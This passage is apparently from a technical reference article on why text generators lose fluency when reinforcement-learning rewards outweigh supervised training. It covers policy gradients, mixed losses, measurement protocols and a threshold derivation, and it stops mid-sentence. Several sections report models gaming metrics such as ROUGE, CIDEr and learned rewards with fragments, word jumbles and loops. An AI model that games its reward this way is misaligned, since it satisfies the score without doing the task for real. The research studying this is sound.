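# Loss of fluency when reinforcement learning outweighs supervised training in text generators

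## How a text generator is trained on examples and on a reward together

A text generator is a program that produces written language, such as a summary, a caption, a conversational reply or a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Nearly all current text generators are neural networks, and developers commonly train them on both examples and a reward. The examples are texts written by people, which the network learns to imitate. The reward is a number that a scoring procedure assigns to a text the network has produced. When the reward has too much weight in training, the score rises but the text loses fluency, and sentences become repetitive, break off halfway or stop being grammatical. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text seems to a competent speaker, whether or not it is true or useful.

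Researchers first saw the problem in the summarisation, captioning and dialogue systems of 2015 to 2020. It has returned in a somewhat different form in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which are still trained with the same two losses.

### Learning from human text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input x, such as a news article, and the tokens generated so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end token. The program can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

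Training on human text uses the same prediction. For a human-written text with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, the supervised loss is

L_sup = − Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, x)

Each term is small when the model gives the human's next token a high probability. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. Researchers also call this loss the maximum-likelihood or cross-entropy loss, and they call the training procedure teacher forcing.

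The exponential of the average loss per token is called the perplexity, and it is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) reports a perplexity of 50 for a good model on one of its datasets and about 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for an untrained one. Fluency is largely a by-product of this kind of training, because people's sentences are mostly grammatical and giving probability to ungrammatical continuations increases the loss.

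### Why imitation seemed insufficient

By 2015 researchers had two complaints about the supervised loss. One concerns the prefix, the tokens that come before the one being predicted. The model trains on prefixes written by people, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that an early mistake can put the model in a situation it never met in training, where it makes more mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias, a name still in use.

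Scheduled sampling, the remedy that Bengio and colleagues proposed, randomly gives the model either the true previous token or its own guess at each step in training, and the guesses become more frequent as training goes on. On image captions this raised CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. Feeding the model only its own guesses throughout training gave 49.7. Ranzato and colleagues found a flaw in the scheme. Each target word keeps its position even when the model's wording has shifted. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again, so the model is trained to repeat the word.

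Later measurements disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a model trained on Wikipedia articles either human prefixes or its own, and compared the continuations. For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the two sets had quality scores within one per cent of each other, although exposure bias should have given human prefixes an advantage that grew with their length. The model produced fairly good text even when the experimenters shuffled the words of the prefix.

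Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They added up the errors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, over passages of up to 512 tokens, using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the ideal writer. The total error grew almost with the square of the passage length. It was 61 per cent higher under greedy decoding, and 39 per cent higher under sampling, than it would have been if errors had not accumulated. This difference between decoding methods probably explains part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, who mainly used sampling.

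Repetition alone is weak evidence that reward training has damaged a model. In the same experiment, GPT-2 had no reward training, yet about 90 per cent of the four-token sequences in its output were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 19 per cent under sampling.

The other complaint was that supervised training minimizes cross-entropy, while researchers judged the output by other measures. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human translation, and summaries with ROUGE, which in its basic form measures how much of a human summary's wording appears in the output. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) observed in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that the supervised loss also doesn't rank imperfect outputs. A near miss should be more probable than gibberish, but training only on correct translations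 provides no examples of either. The loss is also computed against a single summary, although an article has many good ones.

Ordinary gradient-based training cannot optimize ROUGE directly. The score is a count that jumps when a word changes and is otherwise flat, so it provides no usable gradient.

### The reward loss

Reinforcement learning gets round the missing slope. The model samples a text s, a scorer returns a number r(s), and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, the sum of p(s) · r(s) over all possible texts. Only p depends on the network's weights. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

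∇ E[r(s)] = E[ r(s) · ∇ log p(s) ]

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that uses it. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so a single sample gives a noisy but usable estimate. The scorer can be any procedure that outputs a number.

Because ROUGE scores are never negative, the formula pushes up the probability of nearly every sample, though it pushes bad samples up less. Subtracting a baseline, a typical score for the same input, corrects this. A baseline that does not depend on the sample leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all texts sum to one, and it can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small predictor to supply the baseline, while Wu and colleagues used the mean score of 15 samples.

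Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had a neater idea, the self-critical baseline. They let the model produce its greedy output g for the same input and used that output's score. Written as a loss to minimise, the result is

L_rew = − (r(s) − r(g)) · Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x)

A sample that beats what the model would have produced in actual use gains probability, and a sample that falls short loses it.

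In one example update, a summariser samples a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.45, and its greedy summary of the same article scores 0.40. The difference, 0.05, multiplies the log-probability of every token in the sample. At one position, the sampled token had a probability of 0.20, the most likely token 0.50 and a third token the remaining 0.30. The slope of the loss with respect to the sampled token's raw score (the network's output before it is normalised to a probability) is 0.05 × (0.20 − 1) = −0.04. For the other two tokens, the slopes are 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. A step of size 1 against these slopes, followed by renormalising, raises the sampled token's probability from 0.200 to 0.210 and lowers the most likely token's from 0.500 to 0.492. If the sample had scored 0.30, the multiplier would have been −0.10 and the sampled token would have become less likely.

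Supervised training on a human token uses the same calculation, with a weight of 1 instead of 0.05. In that sense, the reward loss trains the model to imitate its own output, with a weight that can be negative. Every token in the sample gets the same weight, so a clumsy phrase in a high-scoring summary becomes more probable along with the words that raised the score.

The method substantially raised the scores it was used to optimize. With their simplest captioning model, Rennie and colleagues raised CIDEr from 90.9 after supervised training to 106.3, and their best system raised the record on the public captioning benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, later replaced the greedy baseline with a better one that required no extra computation.

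### Putting the two losses together

Reward training cannot start from an untrained model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, such a model would almost never produce a text worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in any reasonable time. Supervised training therefore usually comes first, followed by reward training. Their method, MIXER, makes the switch gradually, training a growing part of each sentence on the reward. Wu and colleagues trained their translation model on the supervised loss until it stopped improving, and then introduced the reward.

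In that second phase a developer can drop the supervised loss, as Rennie and colleagues did, or keep it running alongside. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, argued for keeping it. ROUGE can rise without any gain in readability, they reasoned, whereas the supervised loss measures how probable human wording is under the model, so its presence should hold the summaries closer to natural language. Their mixed loss is

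L_mix = γ · L_rew + (1 − γ) · L_sup

with γ between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues instead gave the reward a weight of 1 and put a small factor on the supervised part. A single number makes such recipes comparable. The mixing weight λ is the weight of the reward loss divided by the weight of the supervised loss, so that, apart from an overall scale,

L_mix = L_sup + λ · L_rew

In the notation of Paulus and colleagues, λ equals γ / (1 − γ), so a γ of 0.5 gives a λ of 1 and a γ of 0.9 gives a λ of 9. The model learns only by imitating examples when λ is 0, and its training approaches using the reward alone as λ grows without limit.

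Published systems use widely different values of λ, and a large λ does not by itself mean that the reward dominates. In the worked example, the reward's push on a token was multiplied by 0.05, so λ would have to reach 20 for the reward to push a token as hard as the supervised loss pushes a human token of the same probability. The reward's influence depends on both λ and the typical gap between sample and baseline, which depends on the reward and changes during training.

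### Rewards that leave grammar out

A secondary reward is a score for something other than natural wording, such as word overlap with a reference summary. It can also measure success at a task, such as the value of the deal a dialogue system negotiates, or the correctness of a final answer, which a program can check against the known solution.

Such scores reflect grammar only incidentally, if at all. The simplest version of ROUGE compares single words, so "police arrest two men after robbery" and "men after two robbery police arrest" get the same score. Versions that compare word pairs or longer shared sequences depend on word order, but an unfinished sentence at the end lowers the score only slightly. The value of a deal depends on the agreed terms, not on how the offers are worded, and an answer checker typically compares one number or expression with another.

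Rennie and colleagues used a variant of CIDEr that already contained safeguards against gaming, including one on sentence length. Even so, in runs where they did not count the end token as a word, trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in score. Counting the end token, which makes an unfinished caption score much lower, fixed the problem completely. However, this change to the reward closed only the one loophole that the researchers had happened to notice.

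Training on one score can also lower others. When the same team trained on METEOR, another overlap score, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9 while CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5, well below the purely supervised model. Wu and colleagues also found that their gains in BLEU did not show up in human evaluation. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) connect this kind of result with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it the target.

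### From mixed losses to today's pipeline

Large language models still go through both kinds of training, now mostly one after the other. Pretraining uses a next-token prediction loss on an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to prompts paired with good responses, and reward training follows. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and training against a checking program teaches judgment.

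The main change since 2017 is the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses, and a second network (the reward model, or preference model) learns to predict their choices. Its output replaces ROUGE as the reward. The textbook overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the standard three-stage recipe. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses the same approach, with a publicly available reward model to score the texts the generator samples during training (rollouts) and a deduction for excessive length.

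The alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose RLVR because every prompt in their training set allowed such a check, so they could avoid the noise of a learned judge. An answer checker's score normally doesn't reflect bad prose, whereas a preference model's score can, because the model predicts the choices of people who read the responses.

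Much of the older machinery is still recognisable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this stage, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the group, much as Wu and colleagues compared each translation with the mean of 15. The supervised loss, on the other hand, has usually gone from the reward stage. In its place many recipes put a reference-model penalty, a cost for moving away from a frozen copy of the supervised model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the common objective as

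maximise E[r(x, s)] − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the model's own texts of log p(s) under the current model minus log p(s) under the frozen copy, and β sets the price. The penalty ties the model to an earlier version of itself, whereas the supervised loss tied it to human writing directly. The older arrangement has not vanished, however. Jiang and colleagues describe a run of methods from 2025 that bring human or expert examples back into the reward stage, among them one that adds a weighted supervised loss to the GRPO loss.

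## How to recognise and measure the loss of fluency

The best-known measurement of the problem comes from a summarisation experiment by Paulus and colleagues. They trained one network in three ways: on the supervised loss alone, on the reward loss alone, and on both together. In the mixed loss they set γ, the reward's share, to 0.9984, so λ was 0.9984 / 0.0016, or 624. The reward was ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. Both reward-trained versions started from the finished supervised model.

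To compare the scores with human opinion, the researchers drew 100 articles at random from the test set of CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with human-written summaries. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each article with the human and machine summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

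| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Its relevance rating fell too, although ROUGE is supposed to track content. Perhaps raters were less likely to count a point as covered when the sentence about it broke off.

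The reward-only summary of one article, about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins normally and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Stray words and full stops follow. The summary still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, higher than the supervised model's summary (41.58) and the mixed model's (44.00). Short, truncated sentences near the end of a summary were the most common readability fault in the reward-only output.

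The experiment may understate the damage because Paulus and colleagues blocked their models from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary at test time. Longer repetitions therefore could not appear, whatever the training had done. The Button summaries also show why fluency needs its own rating. The mixed model wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but makes no sense. The supervised-only summary contains a stray fragment, "The Briton.", so a fragment alone doesn't prove that a reward caused it.

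### Fluency can fall while supervised training continues

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019), adding the supervised loss to the reward did not fully solve the fluency problem, although it appears to in the table above. Their model reads a passage with a marked answer and writes a question for that answer. After supervised training, they fine-tuned it on several rewards, including how well a question-answering system recovered the marked answer from the generated question, low perplexity under a separate language model, and the score of a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a person or the model wrote a question.

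Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 3.34 before the reward phase and 3.05 after training on the question-answering and language-model rewards together. It was 2.89 when training also used a reward from a discriminator that kept learning during the run. Questions written by people scored 4.67. Relevance also fell, from 3.12 to 2.75 with the first two rewards and to 2.82 with all three.

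Meanwhile, the rewards rose. In the model with a fluency of 3.05, the question-answering score rose by 2.0 points and perplexity fell by 16.3, so the automatic measure of fluency improved while people found the questions less fluent. Across all the rated questions, the correlation between the language-model score and human fluency ratings was only 0.355, which means the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings. It was fairly good at identifying the very worst questions but poor at ranking the rest.

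Training on a single reward produced cruder failures. With the question-answering reward alone, perplexity rose by 226. In one passage, the answer, "john wesley and charles wesley", comes just before the word "anglicans". The model generated "who in anglicans ?", which directs the answering system to the right place but is barely a question. With the language-model reward alone, the model kept repeating "according to the writings of the church 's founders".

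Hosking and Riedel kept applying the supervised loss throughout the reward phase, but this alone did not protect fluency. They do not report the weight they gave it.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the effect on fluency depends heavily on the reward. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) also kept the supervised loss in the total and tried three rewards separately. Raters who did not know which model wrote each question gave the supervised-only model 3.98 out of 5 for fluency. Adding a reward for relevance to the document raised this to 4.24 and cut the share of unreadable questions from 11.8 to 4.4 per cent. A reward for answerability, based on the confidence of a question-answering model, lowered fluency to 3.82. That drop is small, but the same reward also reduced the share of questions that people judged answerable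 from 0.67 to 0.46, although it was meant to increase it.

*A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) contains the most complete comparison of the three kinds of training outside summarisation. Its model rewrites negative restaurant reviews as positive ones, or the reverse, and should leave the rest of the content unchanged. The reward combines a classifier's probability that the new sentence has the desired sentiment with the probability that a second model can reconstruct the original from it. No paired reviews exist for supervised training, so the researchers used real reviews as targets and machine-written versions with the opposite sentiment as inputs. Three annotators with a background in linguistics rated the output from 1 to 5 without knowing its origin.

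| Training | Sentiment | Content kept | Fluency | Rated 4 or 5 on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Reward only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Without the supervised loss, the model could turn "really slow and lazy service" into "really great and great service". This output earns a high reward because the classifier detects only praise and most of the original wording remains. Training on both losses brought fluency back to the supervised level and kept most of the gain in sentiment. The supervised-only and reward-only models have almost the same overall success rate (last column), even though the first is weak on sentiment and the second on fluency, so an overall score is not enough to detect a loss of fluency.

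### Symptoms and measures

No single measure catches every form of the damage. The common symptoms each have a natural test, and each test has gaps.

| Symptom | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words and phrases | Number of repeated word sequences in each text | Unfinished sentences; a stock phrase that appears once in every text |
| Sentences that stop halfway | Share of texts that end on a preposition, conjunction or article | Fragments that end on another kind of word, or that occur mid-text |
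| Output in the wrong language | A language identifier, run on each sentence | Single foreign words; bad grammar in the right language |
| Improbable wording | Perplexity under a separate language model | Loops and clichés |
| General awkwardness | Blind human rating | Rare faults, if the sample is small |

The ending test takes the least effort, because it needs only a list of words that make bad endings. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) applied it to captioning models that they had trained on the overlap score CIDEr. Of the captions from their basic model, 46.4 per cent ended in a fragment such as "with a" or "on a", as did 43.7 per cent of those from a version that could attend to parts of the image. Before reward training, the rate was zero for both models. CIDEr rewarded the fragments, giving "A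 tall building with a clock tower with a" a score of 160.1. When the researchers cut the bad endings from the second model's captions, its average score fell from 105.7 to 100.8.

People almost never end a sentence this way, and neither did the supervised models, so even a modest rate of bad endings is strong evidence against the reward. But the list of words has to suit the task. In the Button summary, it would miss both "Lewis Hamilton has.", which ends on a verb, and "In 11 races.", which ends on a noun.

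For repetition, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, use a measure called Rep-n, the average number of repeated n-word sequences in a caption. They also describe three typical faults of captioners trained on image-matching rewards, which make a handy test of the measure:

- "a man playing with a cat in" has an unfinished ending. The only repeated word is "a", as in many good captions, so Rep-n shows nothing unusual.
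- "a man with an umbrella in the background background" has one repeated word and no repeated pair. Rep-1 gives it the same count as the caption above, and the ending test passes it because it ends on a noun.
- "a cat in the garden and a cat in the garden" has four repeated pairs and two repeated four-word sequences. Rep-2 and Rep-4 both catch it.

A separate count of immediately doubled words would catch the umbrella caption.

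The two measures can also give opposite results for a whole model. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) trained one captioner on different rewards. After supervised training alone, the average caption had 1.47 repeated words, and 0.3 per cent of captions ended badly. Training on CIDEr reduced the repeated words to 1.32 but raised bad endings to 24.7 per cent, so measuring repetition alone would have suggested that fluency had improved. Training on their own image-matching score, PAC-S++, raised the repeated words to 5.13 but kept bad endings to 0.7 per cent. Training on CLIP-S, an older score for how well a caption fits an image, made both much worse, with 12.2 repeated words and bad endings in 99.2 per cent of captions.

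That last percentage may not be typical. With a larger image encoder, CLIP-S training produced nearly as many repeated words (11.2) but bad endings in only 34.8 per cent of captions. The symptoms can evidently change with the details of the set-up, so a developer who tracks only one symptom from an earlier run may miss a different one in the next.

Another weakness of Rep-1 is that it is a count per caption, so it grows with length, and even a good long caption may use "a" four times. Counting repeated sequences of two to four words is more informative, as is dividing the count by the length of the text.

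Counting repetition within each text also misses repetition across texts. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, 45.0 per cent of the questions from the answerability-trained model were "what year" questions, compared with 11.2 per cent from the supervised-only model, though any one of these questions might read well. An evaluator can detect this repetition by listing the most frequent phrases in the whole set of outputs and comparing their frequencies with the supervised model's.

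A language identifier, a small classifier that labels text by language, should run on single sentences, because one sentence of Chinese in a long English answer barely affects the label of the whole. Formulas, code and proper names cause false alarms. Perplexity cannot replace the identifier, because a scoring model that has learned several languages may assign high probability to a correct French sentence even in an answer that should have been in English.

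### What perplexity can and cannot show

Researchers use "perplexity" for two different quantities. One is the perplexity of the model's output under a separate language model, which roughly tests the output's wording. The other is the perplexity of human text under the trained model, which shows how much probability the model still gives to human wording. Neither measure is reliable on its own. In the Hosking and Riedel model whose fluency fell to 3.05, output perplexity improved, and the model's loss on human questions improved slightly.

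Output perplexity fails most strikingly on loops. Suppose that a model writes a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 30 and then repeats it nine times. The repeats are easy to predict once the scoring model has seen the sentence, so suppose that it gives every repeated token a probability of 0.95. The average negative log-probability over all 200 tokens is (20 × 3.40 + 180 × 0.051) / 200, or about 0.39. This gives a perplexity of about 1.5, so the looping text scores far better than the single sentence.

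The assumed 0.95 is realistic. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed repeated sentences to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the probability of another repetition. That probability rose with each copy and passed 0.9 within a few copies.

High perplexity is also an unreliable sign of nonsense. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) scored six-token stretches of generated text without their context, and even the stretches with the highest perplexity were coherent. Lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.2, which makes a model choose likely tokens more often, produced more repetitive text but barely changed the average perplexity of the stretches, which went from 8.5 to 8.7. The method partly explains this result, because six tokens are too few to contain most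 loops, but the result still shows that a short-range score can reveal little about repetition.

Rare words distort the score as well. Xie and colleagues found two generated questions with the same fault, a name repeated after the question mark. The language model gave a high fluency reward to "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" and a low one to the version about Kenji Mizoguchi, a Japanese film director. The score depended more on how common the name was than on the error.

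Perplexity is still useful for detecting the kind of collapse that the question-answering reward caused, which raised perplexity by 226. The safest way to use it is to compare models on identical inputs, so that the same names and topics come up, and to look at unusually low values as well as high ones. It is much less useful as a test once it has been part of the reward.

### Human ratings

Of these measures, only blind human rating covers fluency in general, and overlap scores cannot replace it. Luo and colleagues compared automatic and human scores across the systems in their study. BLEU correlated almost perfectly with human ratings of content preservation, at 0.96 and 0.99 on two datasets. Its correlations with fluency ratings were 0.72 and 0.76, and neither was statistically significant with so few systems.

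Human ratings depend heavily on the question raters are asked. Guo and colleagues asked volunteers which of two captions was better, one from the reward-trained model, which produced many bad endings, or one from a version that could not produce them. Of 1,000 judgments, 400 favoured the version without bad endings, 251 favoured the reward-trained model and 349 were ties. Asking which caption is better invites raters to weigh accuracy against grammar, and the resulting preference is much milder than the difference in endings.

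Xie and colleagues used a more precise questionnaire, in which raters first decided whether a question was readable at all. If it was unreadable, they gave it the lowest fluency score and skipped the remaining criteria, since nobody can judge the relevance of an unreadable sentence. They scored the fluency of readable questions by the number of grammatical errors. This design gives the share of unreadable questions as well as an average fluency score, and the two can move in different directions. The answerability reward lowered average fluency, yet the share of unreadable questions was 11.0 per cent, slightly below the supervised model's 11.8.

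Scores from different studies are not comparable. The supervised-only generators in the two question-writing studies scored 3.34 and 3.98 on scales of 1 to 5, but the datasets, raters and instructions all differed. Reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, also need tests of whether a reader can follow them. A later section covers those tests.

### A short test protocol

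These results suggest a procedure that a small team can carry out in a few days.

1. **Keep the supervised-only model as the baseline.** This is the saved copy from which reward training began. Every measure below should run on it, on the reward-trained model and on human-written texts for the same task. Supervised models also produce fragments, loops and unreadable sentences, so only the difference between the two models can count against the reward. If the reward phase was long, a second baseline that received the same amount of additional supervised training is worth having.

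2. **Fix the inputs and the decoding settings.** Use a few hundred inputs that neither model has trained on, and include some that call for lists or other structured output. In the tests of Chen and Wang, one model looped on none of its ordinary prose prompts and on 21 per cent of its structured ones. Use the same sampling method, temperature and length limit for both models. Some common settings discard all but the most probable tokens, which can make a loop impossible to leave once it has started.

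3. **Turn off repetition blocking for the main comparison.** Then repeat the test with the settings that users will get. The first run measures what training did to the model, and the second measures what readers will see.

4. **Run the cheap measures together.** Record the length of each text and whether it hit the length limit, repeated sequences of two to four words, doubled words, bad endings, the language of each sentence, and perplexity under a model that played no part in the reward. Compare the most frequent phrases across all outputs. A clean result on a small sample proves little: if none of 200 texts has a bad ending, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

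5. **Collect blind ratings on 100 to 200 inputs.** Have three to five people rate each text, with outputs of both models and human texts in random order. Ask first whether the text is readable, then about its grammar, and only then, as a separate question, about its content.

6. **Read the highest-scoring outputs.** The broken Button summary beat both of its rivals on ROUGE-1, and bad endings raised CIDEr. If a reward favours damaged text, the damage is likely to be concentrated among the texts that the reward ranks best.

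7. **Repeat the cheap measures during training.** Plot them beside the reward at regular intervals. If the reward is still rising when bad endings or repetitions begin to climb above the baseline, an earlier copy of the model may be the better one to keep, and the human ratings should include it.

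## Why a dominant reward produces unnatural sentences

Reward training teaches a model to write broken sentences regularly when the reward doesn't penalize the fault, so that a broken sentence scores higher than a natural one, and the supervised loss is too weak to prevent it.

### Faults that cost no reward

Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a network on about 110,000 recipes to write the instructions for a dish from its title and ingredients. They wanted the steps in a sensible order, which overlap scores hardly measure, so they trained a second network, the teacher, to supply the reward. The teacher converts a recipe into a vector (a list of numbers). It learned from human recipes to produce very different vectors for a recipe and for the same recipe with its sentences in reverse order. A generated recipe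 earns a high reward when its vector is closer to the human recipe's vector than to the reversed recipe's.

Within a sentence, the teacher adds up the vectors of the words, so "Melt the butter in a pan" and "pan butter a in the melt" have the same effect on the reward. Bosselut and colleagues chose this design so that the teacher would respond to the order of sentences and not of words, but it meant that only the supervised loss trained the model in grammar. When they trained without that loss, the model generated only the word "Here." as a recipe for chili grits. They report that the model quickly learned simple texts that exploited the teacher. The reward does not require a recipe to contain any steps, and a single word can score well if its vector happens to point in the right direction.

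Overlap scores have a less obvious version of the same weakness. They compare the output with one human text, but the input doesn't determine which of many possible wordings the human chose. Suppose a news story has two equally likely human summaries, "police arrest two men" and "officers hold two suspects", and the reward is a common single-word form of ROUGE. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of the human summary's words that appear in the output and the share of the output's words that appear in the human summary.

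| Output | Score if the human wrote "police arrest…" | Score if the human wrote "officers hold…" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| police arrest two men | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| officers hold two suspects | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| police officers arrest hold two men suspects | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The jumble in the last row scores higher on average than either sentence because it combines words from both, so a model that maximises this reward should write lists of words instead of sentences.

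### How large the weight must be

The supervised loss opposes such texts, and in an idealised case it is possible to calculate exactly when it fails. Take a single input, and suppose that the model can give any text any probability and that training runs until the mixed loss is as low as it can go. Write p(i) for the model's probability of text i, d(i) for the probability that a person would write it, and r(i) for its average reward. Minimising the mixed loss is then the same as maximising

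λ · Σ p(i) r(i) + Σ d(i) ln p(i)

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the negative supervised loss. A baseline does not change the solution. According to *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), developers who train reasoning models on a weighted combination of the two set the weight by rules of thumb.

Let B be the text with the highest reward, and suppose it is unnatural and no person would write it, so d(B) = 0. In the simplest case, there is only one human phrasing, with a reward of 0.40, and B has a reward of 0.50. If the model starts with all its probability on the human phrasing and moves a small amount ε to B, the expected reward rises by 0.10ε, which adds 0.10λε to the objective. The supervised part falls by about ε, because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε. The move therefore raises the objective only if 0.10λ is greater than 1, or λ is above 10.

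Above that threshold, the model keeps moving probability to B, but each further step lowers ln p by more, because the slope of ln p is 1/p, which grows as p shrinks. The process stops when 1/p equals 0.10λ, leaving the human phrasing with a probability of 10/λ and B with the rest.

| λ | Probability of the human phrasing | Probability of B | Expected reward | Rise in supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
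| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 2.30 |

With many human phrasings the argument is the same. At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth equally much on every text that has any, or the model could gain by moving some from one text to another. If μ stands for this common value, then for each human text

λ r(i) + d(i)/p(i) = μ, and so p(i) = d(i) / (μ − λ r(i))

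In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) derived a solution of this form while analyzing the game-playing program AlphaZero. They also showed that penalizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction, as reference-model penalties normally do, gives an exponential formula instead.

Since d(B) is zero, extra probability on B is always worth λ r(B), however much B already has. B therefore stays at zero until μ has come down to λ r(B). Putting that value into the formula and requiring the probabilities of the human texts to sum to one gives the threshold

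λ* = Σ d(i) / (r(B) − r(i))

where the sum runs over the human texts. For any larger λ, the human texts together keep a probability of λ*/λ, and B gets 1 − λ*/λ. In the robbery example, both human summaries average 0.625 and the jumble about 0.727, so λ* is about 9.8.

Small denominators raise λ* sharply. If one human phrasing in ten scored 0.49 instead of 0.40, λ* would rise from 10 to 0.9/0.10 + 0.1/0.01 = 19. If any human phrasing scored as high as B, no finite λ would be enough. Because B has to outscore every natural text, not just the typical one, a developer can protect fluency either by lowering λ or by choosing a reward on which some natural texts reach the maximum.

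Without a supervised loss, this protection disappears and the expected reward becomes the whole objective. Putting all probability on the top-scoring text maximises that reward, even if a natural text scores only slightly less. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards such collapse to the expected-reward objective itself.

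The sharp threshold depends on d(B) being exactly zero, but people occasionally write fragments, and a neural network never gives any text a probability of zero. If people wrote B once in a thousand times, its probability at the optimum would be 0.2 per cent at a λ of 5, 3 per cent at 10 and 50 per cent at 20. The probability would rise steeply instead of jumping, but around the same value of λ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026), a paper on reasoning models discussed in a later section, proves a bound for the same objective that implies nearly the same probability at a λ of 20.

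### Why the supervised loss hardly notices

At a λ of 20, the model in the example writes B half the time, which any reader would notice, but the supervised loss for the whole sentence rises by only 0.69 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm). If the sentence has 20 tokens, that is 0.035 nats per token, and perplexity on human text rises by about 3.5 per cent, for example from 20 to 20.7. A developer could easily take this for a small side effect of fine-tuning.

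Training computes the supervised loss only on human texts, so the loss rises when those texts lose probability but doesn't depend on where the probability goes. Half the probability could move to "Here." or to an excellent paraphrase missing from the data, and the loss would be the same. Supervised training minimises the forward KL divergence, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, penalises a model wherever the human distribution has probability and the model has too little. The usual reference-model penalty works in the other direction. According to *ARMOR* (2026), it penalises samples that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of valid alternatives.

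Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an extreme example from image generation, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent model p and a useless one q that produces only noise, and combine them so that 99 per cent of the samples come from the useless one. For any real image x,

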